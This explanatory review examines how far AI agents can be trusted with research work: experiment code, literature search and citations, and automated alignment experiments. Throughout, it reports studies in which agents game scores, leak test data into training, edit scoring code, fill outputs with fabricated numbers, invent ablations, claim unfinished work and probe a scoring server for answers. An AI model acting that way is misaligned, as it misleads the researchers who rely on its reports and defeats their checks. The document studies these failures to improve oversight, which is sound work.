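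One type of decision requires much less, as a bet on rain shows. The person thinks the chance of rain is 50%. The agent will estimate either 60% or 40%, and she believes these estimates are far too cautious, because it always rains when the agent says 60% and never when it says 40%. She will be offered a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains, but she doesn't yet know the price. She should let the agent decide. If the price is between 40 and 60 cents, the agent will buy the ticket only when it is going to rain. At any other price, the agent will do what she would have done without it.

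She and the agent still disagree about some bets. If the ticket costs 90 cents and the agent's estimate is 60%, the agent will refuse it, although anyone who knew that estimate and shared her view of the agent would be sure of winning. The refusal doesn't harm her here, because she would have refused a 90-cent ticket herself. But across a wide enough range of decisions, a disagreement like this will sometimes make delegating worse than choosing for herself.

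Herrmann and colleagues assume that both parties have consistent beliefs and goals and always choose what they expect to be best. They concede that this is rarely true of real AI systems, and argue that broad trust would be even harder to justify in systems whose goals nobody can inspect. The result supports delegating research one function at a time. An agent's good record in coding is a reason to delegate more coding to it, but not much of a reason to let it choose the research problems.

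### Other explanations for the order

The amount of training data probably explains part of the order too. Carlsmith treats scarce data as a separate obstacle, because alignment is a young field with few examples and few experts to give feedback. If data explained the order instead of ease of checking, AI would first take over the kinds of work with the most written examples, and new examples would let it take over a function sooner even if the work stayed just as hard to check.

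Data is hard to separate from checkability, though. Jason Wei proposes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that AI is easier to train on tasks that are easier to verify. Developers can let a model attempt a programming problem thousands of times and reward the attempts that pass the tests, without anyone writing more examples. Philosophy and political strategy are better for telling the two explanations apart, because people have written a great deal about both but have trouble agreeing on what is right. If the amount of data were decisive, researchers might have started relying on AI for strategic arguments about as early as for code. They don't seem to have done so, although a large body of published argument may not contain many good examples.

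Task length may also affect which work goes to AI first, but it does not explain the order by itself. If it did, researchers would hand over a ten-minute decision about what to run next before an eight-hour program. *GDPval* found that models did best on tasks that take people less than two hours, and got steadily worse as tasks got longer. But in Anthropic's 2025 staff interviews, one person said that a task of under ten minutes was usually not worth giving to Claude. The calculation can account for both findings, because AI is more likely to fail at a longer task, while a very short one leaves little time to save once someone has explained it.

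Researchers may also keep the work they enjoy, but enjoyment seems more likely to decide which of two equally checkable tasks they delegate than to set the overall order. One interviewee told Anthropic that the more exciting a task was, the less likely they were to use Claude for it. In the accompanying survey, staff said that 44% of their Claude-assisted work was work they wouldn't have enjoyed. Yet coding was delegated first, even though some staff said they missed parts of writing code.

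The same interviews give more direct evidence that ease of checking affects what people delegate. Staff told Anthropic that they delegated work that was easy to verify, and one praised Claude for tasks where "validation effort isn't large in comparison to creation effort". But they also delegated work outside their own expertise, which is harder for them to check. A security engineer recalled a clever but dangerous proposal from Claude that only someone with experience would have recognised as a problem. Delegating unfamiliar work can still be worthwhile because it would take the person so long to do alone, but they are more likely to miss an error.

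Usage records also suggest that people delegate more when they can check the work easily. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 coding sessions. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. Claude also did more work per instruction for people who knew the subject better. This could be because experts check work faster, but it could also be because they explain tasks better. A better experiment would give half of a research group automatic tests for a task and have the other half check it by hand. The AI, the length of the task and its appeal would be the same for both halves, so if ease of checking drives delegation, the half with the tests should delegate more of the task.

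## Writing and running experiment code

Code is easy to check when a mistake makes it crash or fail a test. But many mistakes in experiment code are silent errors, where the program runs to the end and prints a plausible but wrong number. These errors can go unnoticed because nobody knew the right number beforehand. Agents no longer have much trouble getting experiments to run. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), they did all the engineering for two machine-learning projects, from debugging computing environments to running hundreds of experiments. The evidence on whether the resulting numbers are right is much less encouraging.

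### From specification to results table

Suppose the researcher in the sycophancy project gives an agent a written specification to fine-tune the model on examples of honest correction, measure how often it sides with a mistaken user before and after training, and return a table. The agent goes through the steps below, usually many times.

| Step | What the agent does | How a wrong result can arise without a crash |
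|---|---|---|
| Write | Turns the specification into programs that prepare data, train the model and score its replies | The same claims end up in the training set and the test set, or the program scores the wrong thing |
| Run | Starts the programs | A download fails and the program carries on with an empty or default value |
| Debug | Changes the code until the error message disappears | The fix hides the problem, for example by skipping every reply that the scorer cannot read |
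| Rerun | Repeats the experiment with new settings or a new random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices) | The agent compares runs that used different versions of the code |
| Select | Chooses which run or saved model to keep | The agent keeps the luckiest run |
| Report | Copies numbers into a table and describes them | A real number ends up beside the wrong experiment |

Debugging also affects which errors survive. Agents and people both look for bugs when a program crashes or a result disappoints them, but a mistake that improves the result gives them no reason to look. So even if mistakes raise and lower scores equally often at first, most of those left at the end will be ones that raise scores.

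### Five silent errors

Test data leaks into training when a model is trained on the test questions or near copies of them. This can easily happen by accident with the sycophancy data, because one claim can appear many times with different invented users. If the agent adds the users first and then splits the examples at random, the same claim can end up in both the training and test sets. The model can then do well by memorising claims, and the test no longer shows whether it resists pressure on new ones.

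A wrong prompt template is harder to notice because the program still runs. Developers train chat models on text with special markers that show where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. If a program leaves out these markers or uses those of another model, the model may ramble, continue the user's message, or never answer in the expected form.

This could easily make sycophancy appear to fall when it hasn't. Suppose the original model sides with the mistaken user on 600 of 1,000 test questions, and fine-tuning changes nothing. The agent then tests the fine-tuned model with the wrong template, and 400 of its replies, spread evenly over the questions, are nonsense. The scoring program counts replies that agree with the user and finds none among the 400 and 360 among the rest, so the table shows sycophancy falling from 60% to 36%. That is a bigger drop than Wei and colleagues got from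 a method that worked. Counting the unreadable replies would expose the error, since 360 of the 600 readable replies is still 60%.

A program can also work as written but compute the wrong metric. *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap* (2026) used AI agents to write its analysis scripts. One statistic measured how often decisions in a game agreed, and it initially included decisions made without ammunition. Agreement at those moments probably means little, because there is less to decide. The researchers' checks caught this error.

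A failed run can produce numbers that look like real results. *From FAIR to AWARE* (2026) reports that when a download failed, agents doing earth science put random numbers into variables whose names suggested model output. *PRBench* (2026), which asks agents to reproduce physics papers, describes how this tends to happen. The agent writes plausible simulation code, which then crashes, fails to converge or runs too slowly. The agent then fills the output files using a simplified formula, fixed values or a hand-fitted curve, without finding out what went wrong. Because the files have the right format, they look fine until somebody compares them with the real results. In one task, the two differed by orders of magnitude. In the sycophancy project, if a scoring job crashed and returned zero, the model would appear never to give in.

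The last mistake is to report the best of many runs as if it were typical. In *A Multi-Agent LLM System for Automated Tuning of Specialized Neural Network Models* (2026), the system's search found a configuration with an error of 0.00066. The researchers then retrained that configuration ten times, and all ten runs did worse. Another configuration from the same search held up well, so a good search result isn't always a fluke, but one run isn't enough to tell. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 agent runs on a coding benchmark and found that a single-run score could vary by 2.2 to 6 percentage points depending on which run they picked. A reported gain of two or three points may therefore be noise.

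Small test sets cause the same trouble. In one case from *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), an agent was fine-tuning a model that had started at 47% on a 541-prompt test. The model seemed to reach 52% on a sample of 50 prompts, but the standard error for that sample, a measure of how far chance moves a score, was about 7 points. The agent itself switched to the full set, where the gain vanished.

### Mistakes and shortcuts

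Some wrong results come from shortcuts rather than mistakes. A shortcut is a way of scoring well on the stated measure without doing the intended work, and the finished code may look the same either way. For example, an agent can leak test data into training by mistake, if it splits the data carelessly, or as a shortcut, if it reads which test questions the model failed, writes training examples to cover them and tests again. Deliberate sabotage of research would be a separate category.

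A results table often doesn't show which of the two happened, but the agent's working record can help. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation called InnovationEval, in which agents made many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best one for each dataset. The agents mentioned this in passing or not at all, though their transcripts showed that they were aware of the practice. The task did not allow this selection, and without it little of the claimed improvement remained.

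A clearer specification or a better test can prevent an honest mistake, but instructions do less to prevent shortcuts. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, such as overlap between the training and test data. Five of the seven agents took them more than half the time. The rate was 20.8% for Kimi K2.5 and 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. Prompts that stressed validity did not reliably help. In *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025), when an AI reviewer complained that a paper lacked ablation studies (which remove one part of a method at a time to see what each part contributes), the writing agent often invented some, and the review score went up. Telling the agent not to invent data did not stop this unless it also had enough real results to write about.

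Removing the opportunity to cheat works better. *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) found that agents tried to alter their scoring code in about half of all episodes. Locking that code ended the attempts but increased running time by 25% to 31%. The lock doesn't keep test data out of training, which needs a separate barrier.

The rates in *BAITBENCH* come from tasks that contain bait, so they probably overstate how often agents take shortcuts in ordinary work. *Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) studied records from another benchmark, closer to the sycophancy project, in which an agent has ten hours to fine-tune a small language model for a given test. That benchmark's auditors had found cheating in 11 of 90 runs, eight of them on a single test and none on a mathematics test.

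The types of shortcut also varied by model. Almost every shortcut that Shi and colleagues identified in runs by GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 involved writing training data from test items. The two GPT models took fewer shortcuts, usually by rerunning one recipe with different seeds and keeping the best score. Claude Fable 5 used a wider range of shortcuts, including reporting a score on part of the test as the score on all of it. Safeguards designed around one model's shortcuts could easily miss those used by another.

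### How often the results are wrong

The most carefully controlled of these studies is *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025). It tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two now-old open-source systems that take a project from idea to finished paper. The researchers invented a puzzle about strings of coloured shapes that models were unlikely to have seen in training. They then flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so an honest method could hardly score above 80% or 70%, respectively.

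Neither system trained on the test data in any of its 20 runs. But The AI Scientist v2 replaced the data with its own or used only part of it in five runs, and reported accuracies between 97% and 100% in four of them. Agent Laboratory also replaced or cut down the data in two runs, once explaining in its logs that this would make prototyping faster. Neither of Agent Laboratory's two papers disclosed the change, and The AI Scientist v2 sometimes omitted it too, so readers could mistake these for results on the full original data.

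Luo and colleagues also tested how each system chooses which result to report. They swapped the test scores of five finished candidates so that the one with the best training and validation results had the worst test score. Researchers use validation data to compare versions during development and save test data for one final measurement. After the swap, The AI Scientist v2 chose the candidate with the worst training and validation results in 49% of trials, compared with none before. Agent Laboratory did so in 10%, up from 1%. Such mismatched candidates would be rare in practice, but the swap shows that test scores strongly influenced the choice. If a system uses test scores to choose a candidate, the test no longer gives a fair estimate of how good that candidate is.

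Other studies used general-purpose agents. *MLR-Bench* (2025) reported that Claude Code's results relied on synthetic or placeholder data in eight of ten tasks. For *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues had three agents write 39 computer-science papers each, then compared every paper by hand with its code and logs. The reported results or settings did not match those files in 5% of papers by Codex with GPT-5.4, 31% by Claude Code with Opus 4.6, and 77% by Kimi Code with K2.5.

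Codex's 5% error rate is partly due to its attempting less, which gave it fewer chances to misreport. It planned about half as many experiments per paper as Claude Code did, and 41% of its papers rested on too little evidence, such as one small dataset or one random seed. A low error rate alone is therefore not a good reason to prefer an agent.

Some of the newest models do better, though still not well. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested nine agents on 15 unpublished follow-ups that scientists had proposed to their own papers, in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing. Of the 135 submissions, 114 failed an integrity check. In 90 the paper and the code did not match, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the evidence, and in 68 the agent claimed work it had not completed. Agents presented hard-coded results as computed in only two submissions. An agent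 in *EXP-Bench* (2025) had done the same when it wrote dummy results files instead of running the experiment. GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of its 15 problems, while six of the nine agents passed on none.

The standard was strict, since a submission failed if it missed a single criterion. The judge was GPT-6 Astra itself. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the submissions, it passed twice as many as Astra had, but ranked the groups of developers in the same order. The differences between agents are therefore better evidence than the overall failure rate.

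Most of the wrong numbers were probably the result of bad bookkeeping rather than fraud, though they mislead the reader just as much. Alfaqeeh and colleagues hand-labelled 256 numerical claims from 18 of the submissions and found that about four in five of the unsupported numbers did exist in the agent's files, but came from a different run, metric or experiment. Numbers missing from the files may also be ones that the agent computed but never saved.

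Agents also misread their own results while they work. Shi and colleagues compared agents' judgments of their experiments with the logged outcomes in two settings, a contest to train a small language model faster and a set of chip-design tasks. Of the experiments that agents called improvements, only 16% in the training contest and 29% in chip design beat the best result so far. In the training contest, 60% of follow-up experiments built on a false improvement, so chance influenced much of the work, which a researcher could not tell from the final table alone.

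### Forty runs

These studies mostly count papers or whole projects, so they don't give a rate of silent errors per run. But even a low rate adds up across many runs. If 5% of runs contain a silent error and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one in 40 runs is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%.

The harm from silent errors depends on how the agent uses the runs. An average over all 40 would include about two bad runs and might be only slightly off. But if the agent reports the best run, and a silent error raises a score above anything a sound run can reach, there is an 87% chance that the reported result is wrong. Lowering that chance to 10% would require an error rate of about one run in 380.

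Errors in different runs often have a common cause. If all 40 runs use the same scoring program, and there is a 5% chance that the program is faulty, the fault has a 5% chance of affecting every run and otherwise affects none. Comparing the runs with each other would not reveal the fault, because they would all be wrong in the same way.

### What each check misses

A unit test runs one small piece of code on an input with a known output. For example, it can confirm that the scoring program counts "you're right, it is 956446" as agreement. It catches errors within a piece but not in how the pieces fit together, and in the template example every piece might pass. An agent can also build its own misunderstanding into the test. Lee and colleagues describe how Claude Fable 5 planned to try four types of method at two settings but wrote a launch program that scheduled them at only one. It then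 built a completion checker from the launch program's list, so the checker reported 41 of 41 runs complete while four planned runs were missing. In 58 of the 64 agent records that Lee and colleagues inspected by hand, the agent had accepted a check that was too weak or ignored evidence against its result.

A known-answer run puts a case with a known result through the whole experiment. The sycophancy researcher could enter the original model as both "before" and "after", and any sizeable difference would mean something was wrong. This would expose the template fault, provided the "after" copy went through the same steps as the fine-tuned model. In *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap*, every analysis script had to pass positive and negative controls before it ran on the results. But known-answer runs can miss faults that appear only in the real run. For example,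 a leak from the test set has no effect if no model is trained, and a download that worked in the known-answer run can fail in the real one.

In an independent reimplementation, a second person or agent writes the program again from the specification without seeing the first version. If each version had a 5% chance of an error, and the errors were independent, both would be wrong in only 0.25% of cases, which is about the rate needed to make 40 runs reasonably safe. Even then, the error would escape notice only if both versions gave the same wrong answer. But two copies of the same model may misread the same sentence in the same way, so their errors are unlikely to be fully independent. A second version also doesn't help when the specification is wrong. If it calls for measuring only how often a model yields, two correct programs would both miss that training had made the model stubborn.

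Review by a second model depends heavily on what the reviewer sees. Luo and colleagues gave an AI auditor 200 projects for each of four types of fault, half with the fault and half without, and planted some of the faults themselves. The auditor was right 51% of the time, about chance, when it saw only the paper, and 74% of the time when it also saw the logs and code. Even with the logs and code, it raised a false alarm on 30% of the sound projects. Zhang and colleagues found that an AI reviewer that read only the manuscripts rated Claude Code's papers about as highly as human submissions to a leading conference, although nearly a third of Claude Code's papers did not match their own files.

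A reviewer with access to the files can still miss misattributed numbers by checking only that they appear there. Searching the files for each reported number would have accepted 87% to 95% of the misattributed numbers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues found, because those numbers were in the files. Their checker uses fixed rules to test whether the label beside a stored value matches what the paper claims about it. Human labellers agreed with it on 78 of the 85 claims it certified, but it could certify only about a quarter of all claims, and most of the rest were also correct. An AI verifier accepted more of the correct claims, but also about three times as many misattributed ones. A sensible arrangement might be to apply the rules first and have people check the claims the rules can't settle.

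Anthropic tested the automated reviewer on the bugs behind its past website incidents and found that it would have caught about a third. Good engineers had written that code and missed those bugs, so this is a real gain. But every bug in the test had caused an incident, so somebody eventually noticed it. The test doesn't measure how often the reviewer catches silent errors in experiments, which may never cause an incident. If it caught a third of those too, the chance of at least one error in 40 runs would fall only from 87% to 74%.

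### Comparing AI code with human code

Anthropic makes a fairly good case that AI now writes software about as well as people do. It defines good code as code that works and that another engineer can understand and build on. On the first point, staff correct Claude or take over from it less and less often, and its success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In April, Claude also made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's systems by a factor of a thousand. Staff don't fully agree about readability, but many think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and is roughly equal now.

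Anthropic counts a coding session as a success if another copy of Claude judges that the task clearly succeeded and the user did not have to correct anything. For research code, this standard leaves out whether the program measures what the researcher thinks it measures. A session that produced the false fall in sycophancy could meet it, since the code would run and could be easy to read, and the user would have no complaint. Production software is also tested by use, because errors show up in logs and customers complain, but an experiment may run once, to answer a question that nobody has answered before.

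People also make silent errors. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite an automated check of about 250,000 statistical results in psychology, which found at least one inconsistency in about half of the papers. None of the studies led by Luo, Zhang and Lee gave human researchers the same tasks and audited their code in the same way, so the results cannot show that agents are worse. But equal error rates would not mean equally reliable research, because agents make it easier to run more experiments. If each run has a 5% chance of a silent error, a researcher who goes from four runs a week to 40 raises her weekly chance of at least one such error from 19% to 87%, unless she also checks more.

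## Searching and summarising the literature

A literature search, like a program, can fail silently. An AI tool's summary can read well even when it leaves out the one paper that refutes the idea. Current tools are fairly good at answering questions from the papers they find, but in the hardest tests they find fewer than half of the relevant papers.

### From a question to a cited answer

*OpenScholar* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024) describes one such tool in enough detail to trace how it handles a question. For example, the researcher in the sycophancy project might ask whether training can stop a model from giving in to users without making it stubborn.

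The first step is query expansion. A language model turns the researcher's question into keywords, because the academic search engine that OpenScholar uses cannot handle long questions. If the model chooses "sycophancy" and "fine-tuning", the search may miss papers that call the same behaviour "deference".

OpenScholar then retrieves text from three places. It first searches its own store of 45 million open-access papers, cut into 250-word passages. It represents the question and every passage as lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, and takes the 100 passages closest to the question. It also takes the ten most-cited papers for each keyword from the search engine, and ten results from a web search limited to academic sites. A new paper that nobody has cited yet will rank low in the keyword search. If a paper from the web search is behind a paywall, the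 tool gets only the abstract, which may not mention the paper's limitations.

A slower model then ranks the passages by reading each one together with the question. OpenScholar adjusts this ranking for citation counts and keeps at most three passages per paper. The model that writes the answer therefore reads only excerpts and may miss an important caveat in a passage that was left out.

AI may also misread the text it is given. On RPC-Bench, a set of questions about academic papers, GPT-5 scored 68.2% for correctness and completeness, and 37.46% when the score also accounted for conciseness.

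In the last step, synthesis, the model drafts an answer with citations, writes up to three comments on its own draft, searches again if a comment points to missing material, and revises. It then looks for claims without a citation and adds one from the passages it has. Because it starts from the claim and looks for a source, it can attach a paper that is on the right topic but doesn't support the sentence.

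Newer "deep research" agents search repeatedly, and some follow references from one paper to the next or divide the work among several agents.

### Precision, recall and the missing papers

A search tool's precision is the share of the papers it returns that are relevant. Its recall is the share of all relevant papers that it returns. Suppose 60 relevant papers exist and the tool returns 50 papers, 45 of them relevant. Its precision is 45/50, or 90%, and its recall is 45/60, or 75%.

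The researcher can check precision by skimming the 50 papers and discarding the five irrelevant ones, but she can't check recall because she doesn't know that there are 60 relevant papers. The 15 missing papers may include one that already refuted her idea. If the tool missed papers at random, it would miss that one 25% of the time. The real risk is probably higher, because a refutation is newer than the work it refutes, often has fewer citations, and may describe the problem in different words.

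A second search can help estimate roughly how many papers the first one missed. Suppose a colleague searches independently and finds 40 relevant papers, of which 30 were among the first 45. The first search found 75% of the colleague's papers, which suggests that it found about 75% of all the relevant papers, or 45 out of about 60. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way. The estimate will be too low if both searches tend to miss the same papers, as two tools built on one index easily might.

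Low recall usually wastes more of a researcher's time than low precision. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that a refuting paper exists, and that overlooking it would waste 500 hours. If the tool is as likely to find that paper as any other relevant one, raising recall from 75% to 85% saves 10 hours on average (0.2 × 0.1 × 500). If this adds 50 irrelevant abstracts at five minutes each, reading them takes about four hours, so the longer list is worth having despite its much lower precision.

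### What the tests find

In 2024, Asai and colleagues asked GPT-4o to cite recent literature without a search tool, and it made up 78% to 90% of its citations. Answers from their search-based system, OpenScholar, scored 5% to 7% higher on correctness than those from GPT-4o and from PaperQA2, the tool behind *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (2024).

Scientists also preferred OpenScholar's answers to ones written by experts 51% or 70% of the time, depending on which language model it used. Length may explain part of this, since the two versions' answers averaged 1,447 and 706 words, against 424 for the experts' (Times Higher Education, *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’*). A preference is also weak evidence about recall, because a judge comparing two answers may not notice a paper missing from both. When *Nature* published the work in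 February 2026, the researchers stressed that such systems cannot fully automate the synthesis of scientific literature (Nature Asia, 2026).

*AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025), a later set of tests, scores answering questions and finding papers separately. Agents were given long questions about computer science, and a language model graded their cited answers. The best tools scored about 85 to 88 out of 100, and OpenAI Deep Research scored 79.4. On difficult requests to find papers, a general agent using GPT-5 scored 26.4 and the best tool scored 39.7, though the same tool scored 90.7 when it had to find papers that answered specific biology questions. A tool can therefore be reliable at finding the paper that measured a particular thing but poor at finding what has been written about a topic, which is what a researcher choosing a project usually needs.

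Those results come from 2025 models. In April 2026 the Allen Institute for AI, which built AstaBench, reran it with newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Its *AstaBench update* (2026) reports that the top scores rose substantially in coding and whole projects but only moderately in literature understanding.

Recall looks even worse when the target is everything experts would cite. In *TaxoBench* (2026), the best of seven deep research agents found 20.92% of the papers experts had cited on a topic, and the highest precision among the seven was 29.35%. In a retest with three newer agents, the best recall rose to 25.14%, mainly because the newer agents listed more papers, which lowered precision.

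The AutoResearchBench Team's 2026 benchmark has 600 questions that require an agent to find a specific result in the literature, and 400 that require it to collect every paper meeting certain conditions. The best models got well under 20% of the first kind right. Kimi K2.5's success rate rose from 6% of questions with one attempt to 24% when one success in 16 attempts was enough. But a researcher who doesn't know the answer still has to work out which of the 16 attempts to believe.

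For the second kind, the benchmark divides the number of papers that appear in both the agent's list and the correct list by the number that appear in either. The search with 75% recall would score 45/65, or 0.69. The best models scored below 0.15. If both lists contained 50 papers, they would have at most 13 in common.

Figures like those in *TaxoBench* assume that the experts' citations are the right answer. *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (2026) disputes this, because authors systematically cite some papers for reasons other than their topic. An agent might score lower for leaving out one of those papers, or for finding a relevant one that the experts overlooked. This is less of a problem for AutoResearchBench, where people checked which papers met the stated conditions. *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* also found that an agent that read the whole query paper and followed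 references recursively had about ten times the recall of an ordinary keyword search. A deep research agent may therefore find far more than a few quick searches would, but still miss most of the relevant literature.

### Three ways a citation can fail

A cited paper may not exist, may not support the claim, or may support it only with limits that the summary leaves out. Nonexistent papers are the easiest of these failures to count, and several groups have counted them in published work. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) and *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) cover AI and security conferences. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) covers three conferences on language processing, and *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) covers computing education. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) analyses 100 invented references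 in papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

| Source | Where | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russinovich and colleagues | NeurIPS and USENIX Security, 2025 | Papers with at least two likely invented references | About 5% |
| Ansari | NeurIPS, 2025 | Papers containing the 100 invented references | 53 papers, about 1% |
| Xu and colleagues | Eight AI and security venues, 2025 | Papers with an invalid reference | 1.61%, up from an average of 0.89% in 2020–2024 |
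| Sakai and colleagues | ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, 2025 | Papers with an invented reference | 275 papers, up from 20 in 2024 |
| *Testing Our Foundations* | SIGCSE Technical Symposium, 2026 | Invented references | 17, up from 3 in 2025 |

The two NeurIPS figures differ partly because they count different things. Russinovich and colleagues used an automated checker and included real titles with largely wrong author lists. Ansari's 100 cases match the number that the detection company GPTZero confirmed individually after saying it had found hundreds, so 1% is best read as a minimum. AI did not cause every case. Some of the invalid references that Xu and colleagues found predate chatbots, and Sakai and colleagues point out that authors can copy a bad entry from Google Scholar or a reference manager.

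Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, tried to exclude such ordinary errors. They searched for 111 million references from four large collections of papers, measured how many they could not match before chatbots became common, and counted only the later excess over that level. They estimated 146,932 invented references for 2025, spread thinly over many papers. When biology preprints with such references were later published in journals, 85.3% of the invented references remained.

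Zhao and colleagues also found that invented references tended to credit researchers who were already prominent. The real references in the same papers showed the same tendency, which Zhao and colleagues treat as suggestive evidence about what AI recommends. A tool that ranks by citation count, as OpenScholar partly does, would also tend to favour prominent researchers. A refutation by an unknown author would then be among the papers most likely to be overlooked.

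Invented references are cheap to catch. Russinovich and colleagues' checker cost about four cents a paper in one large scan, but it cannot detect when a real paper doesn't support the claim it is cited for. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) examines how often cited sources support the claims in deep research reports, and describes current systems as performing poorly. It compares how these systems pass information between agents to a game of telephone, in which each retelling can alter the message. The changes it tested raised the share of supported claims by only 5 percentage points.

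Developers' own figures support this. *O-Researcher* (2026) reports citation precision on 100 research tasks. Citation precision usually means the share of citations that support the sentence they accompany, not the precision of a search. Perplexity's deep research tool scored 30.56, OpenAI's o3 version 33.46, and the developers' own model 51.45, the best in the comparison. The developers have an interest in their own model ranking first, but even that model scored only about half marks.

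The third failure can pass both checks. For example, a summary of the Google DeepMind sycophancy study could omit the footnote with the contrary results for ChatGPT and Bard, and every claim in the summary would still have a real, supporting source. None of the counts above covers such omissions. The nearest measure is GPT-5's score of about 67% for completeness on RPC-Bench, which suggests that models often leave things out when they answer questions about a paper. The score doesn't show how often the missing part is a limitation of the study.

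### Searching for alignment research

Alignment research is harder to search than most fields because much of it never appears in a journal or at a conference. Researchers post arguments on forums and personal blogs, and companies publish results on their own sites. Ought's prize, OpenAI's 2022 plan and Carlsmith's essay on automating alignment research all appeared as web pages. OpenScholar would probably find none of them, because it stores only academic papers and its web search covers only academic sites.

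The benchmarks have a similar gap. AutoResearchBench includes AI safety among its subjects, but its correct answers are all papers in a preprint archive, so a tool could get full marks without finding any forum posts. None of the benchmarks described here measures how well a tool covers alignment writing. Deep research agents that search the open web can at least find this writing, but they have to judge how much weight a forum comment deserves without peer review or citation counts to guide them.

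The vocabulary is also unsettled. Some researchers write about reward hacking and others about specification gaming, often meaning much the same thing, and a new idea may have no agreed name for years. A person who knows the field will try the other names, but a search tool may do so only if its query expansion includes them.

Negative results are the hardest to find, because researchers seldom publish them. If three groups tried a fine-tuning method, saw no effect and told only their colleagues, even a search tool with perfect recall would not find their results. A researcher with the same idea might then assume it is new. Asking a few people in the field could save her months of work.

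### What researchers hand over and what they read

Xu and colleagues surveyed researchers in a range of fields, not alignment in particular. Of the 94 who gave usable answers, 87.2% used AI tools in their work. Some 41.5% of authors admitted to pasting in reference entries without checking them, and 76.7% of reviewers did not check references thoroughly. The respondents seem to know this is a problem, since 70.2% strongly supported automated checks.

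Finding and sorting papers are good candidates for delegation, because they take days by hand and a person can reject an irrelevant paper in minutes. Summaries are harder to delegate, because a researcher has to read the paper to check whether its summary left out an important limitation, and by then the summary has saved her little time. So it makes sense to rely on summaries for background and to read the few papers the project depends on, such as those whose method she will copy or whose result would make the experiment pointless.

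Whether a researcher takes on a problem often depends on the claim that nobody has tried the idea before. There is no source she can read to check that claim, so she can be no more confident in it than she is in the search.

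## Designing experiments toward a fixed measure

In 2026 Anthropic published two studies of automated alignment researchers, which are agents that design, code, run and revise alignment experiments by themselves within a set task. In both studies, people fixed a numerical score in advance and the agents looked for ways to raise it. The agents beat the human results both times, though neither comparison was on equal terms.

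### Can a weak teacher train a strong student?

People may one day have to supervise AI systems that are smarter than they are. To study this now, researchers use a small model in place of the person and a larger model in place of the smarter system. The small model labels a set of examples, with some mistakes, and the larger one trains on those labels. If the larger model only copies the small one, it will be no better, but the flawed labels might be enough to bring out what it already knows. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to a team of nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6.

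They scored each attempt by the performance gap recovered:

performance gap recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the weak teacher's own accuracy, and the ceiling is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels. With a floor of 60% and a ceiling of 80%, a student that reaches 64.6% has recovered 23% of the gap, and one that reaches 79.4% has recovered 97%. If the gap were only two points wide, going from 23% to 97% would mean improving accuracy by about 1.5 points, so Wen and colleagues chose two models with a substantial gap.

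In the main task, the models had to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, and the best recovered 23% of the gap. According to Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers*, the agents then worked for five more days, a combined 800 hours across all nine, and reached 97%. This cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

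Each agent worked in its own computing environment, from which the researchers had removed the correct labels. It sent its predictions to a scoring server, received a score, and shared findings and code with the other agents. The agents were free to choose the order of their work. During development, Wen and colleagues had tried a fixed sequence from idea to plan to code to full training run, but it gave worse results because agents went straight to full training on ideas that rested on an untested assumption. Without the sequence, agents first tested the assumption with a quick, small experiment, a part of experiment design that people often get wrong.

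The agents needed some help to avoid all doing the same thing. Each one started with a deliberately vague research direction, according to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*. When Wen and colleagues ran a second team without these directions, its agents soon settled on a few approaches, such as having the model learn from its own predictions. That team improved more slowly and finished with a lower score.

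One of the better methods estimates how likely each of the weak teacher's labels is to be wrong, using the teacher's confidence and whether the strong model agrees. It then corrects the labels, trains the strong model on them, and repeats the process using the newly trained model's predictions. The method recovered 78% of the gap.

### How far to trust the 97%

The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked, so they could tune their methods to the test set. Some agents trained models from many random seeds, kept the one that scored best, used it to train the next generation, and repeated the process. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the test set had effectively become a validation set, so the 97% probably overstates how well the method would do on new questions.

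Some agents also extracted correct answers from the scoring server. Suppose the test has 1,000 questions and the gap is 20 points. Changing one wrong answer to a right one raises the score by half a percentage point, so an agent can change a single prediction, submit again and learn the right answer from whether the score went up or down. The agents did this for the five predictions they were least sure of. Limiting submissions stopped such tricks only when agents were allowed no more than about ten in hundreds of hours of work.

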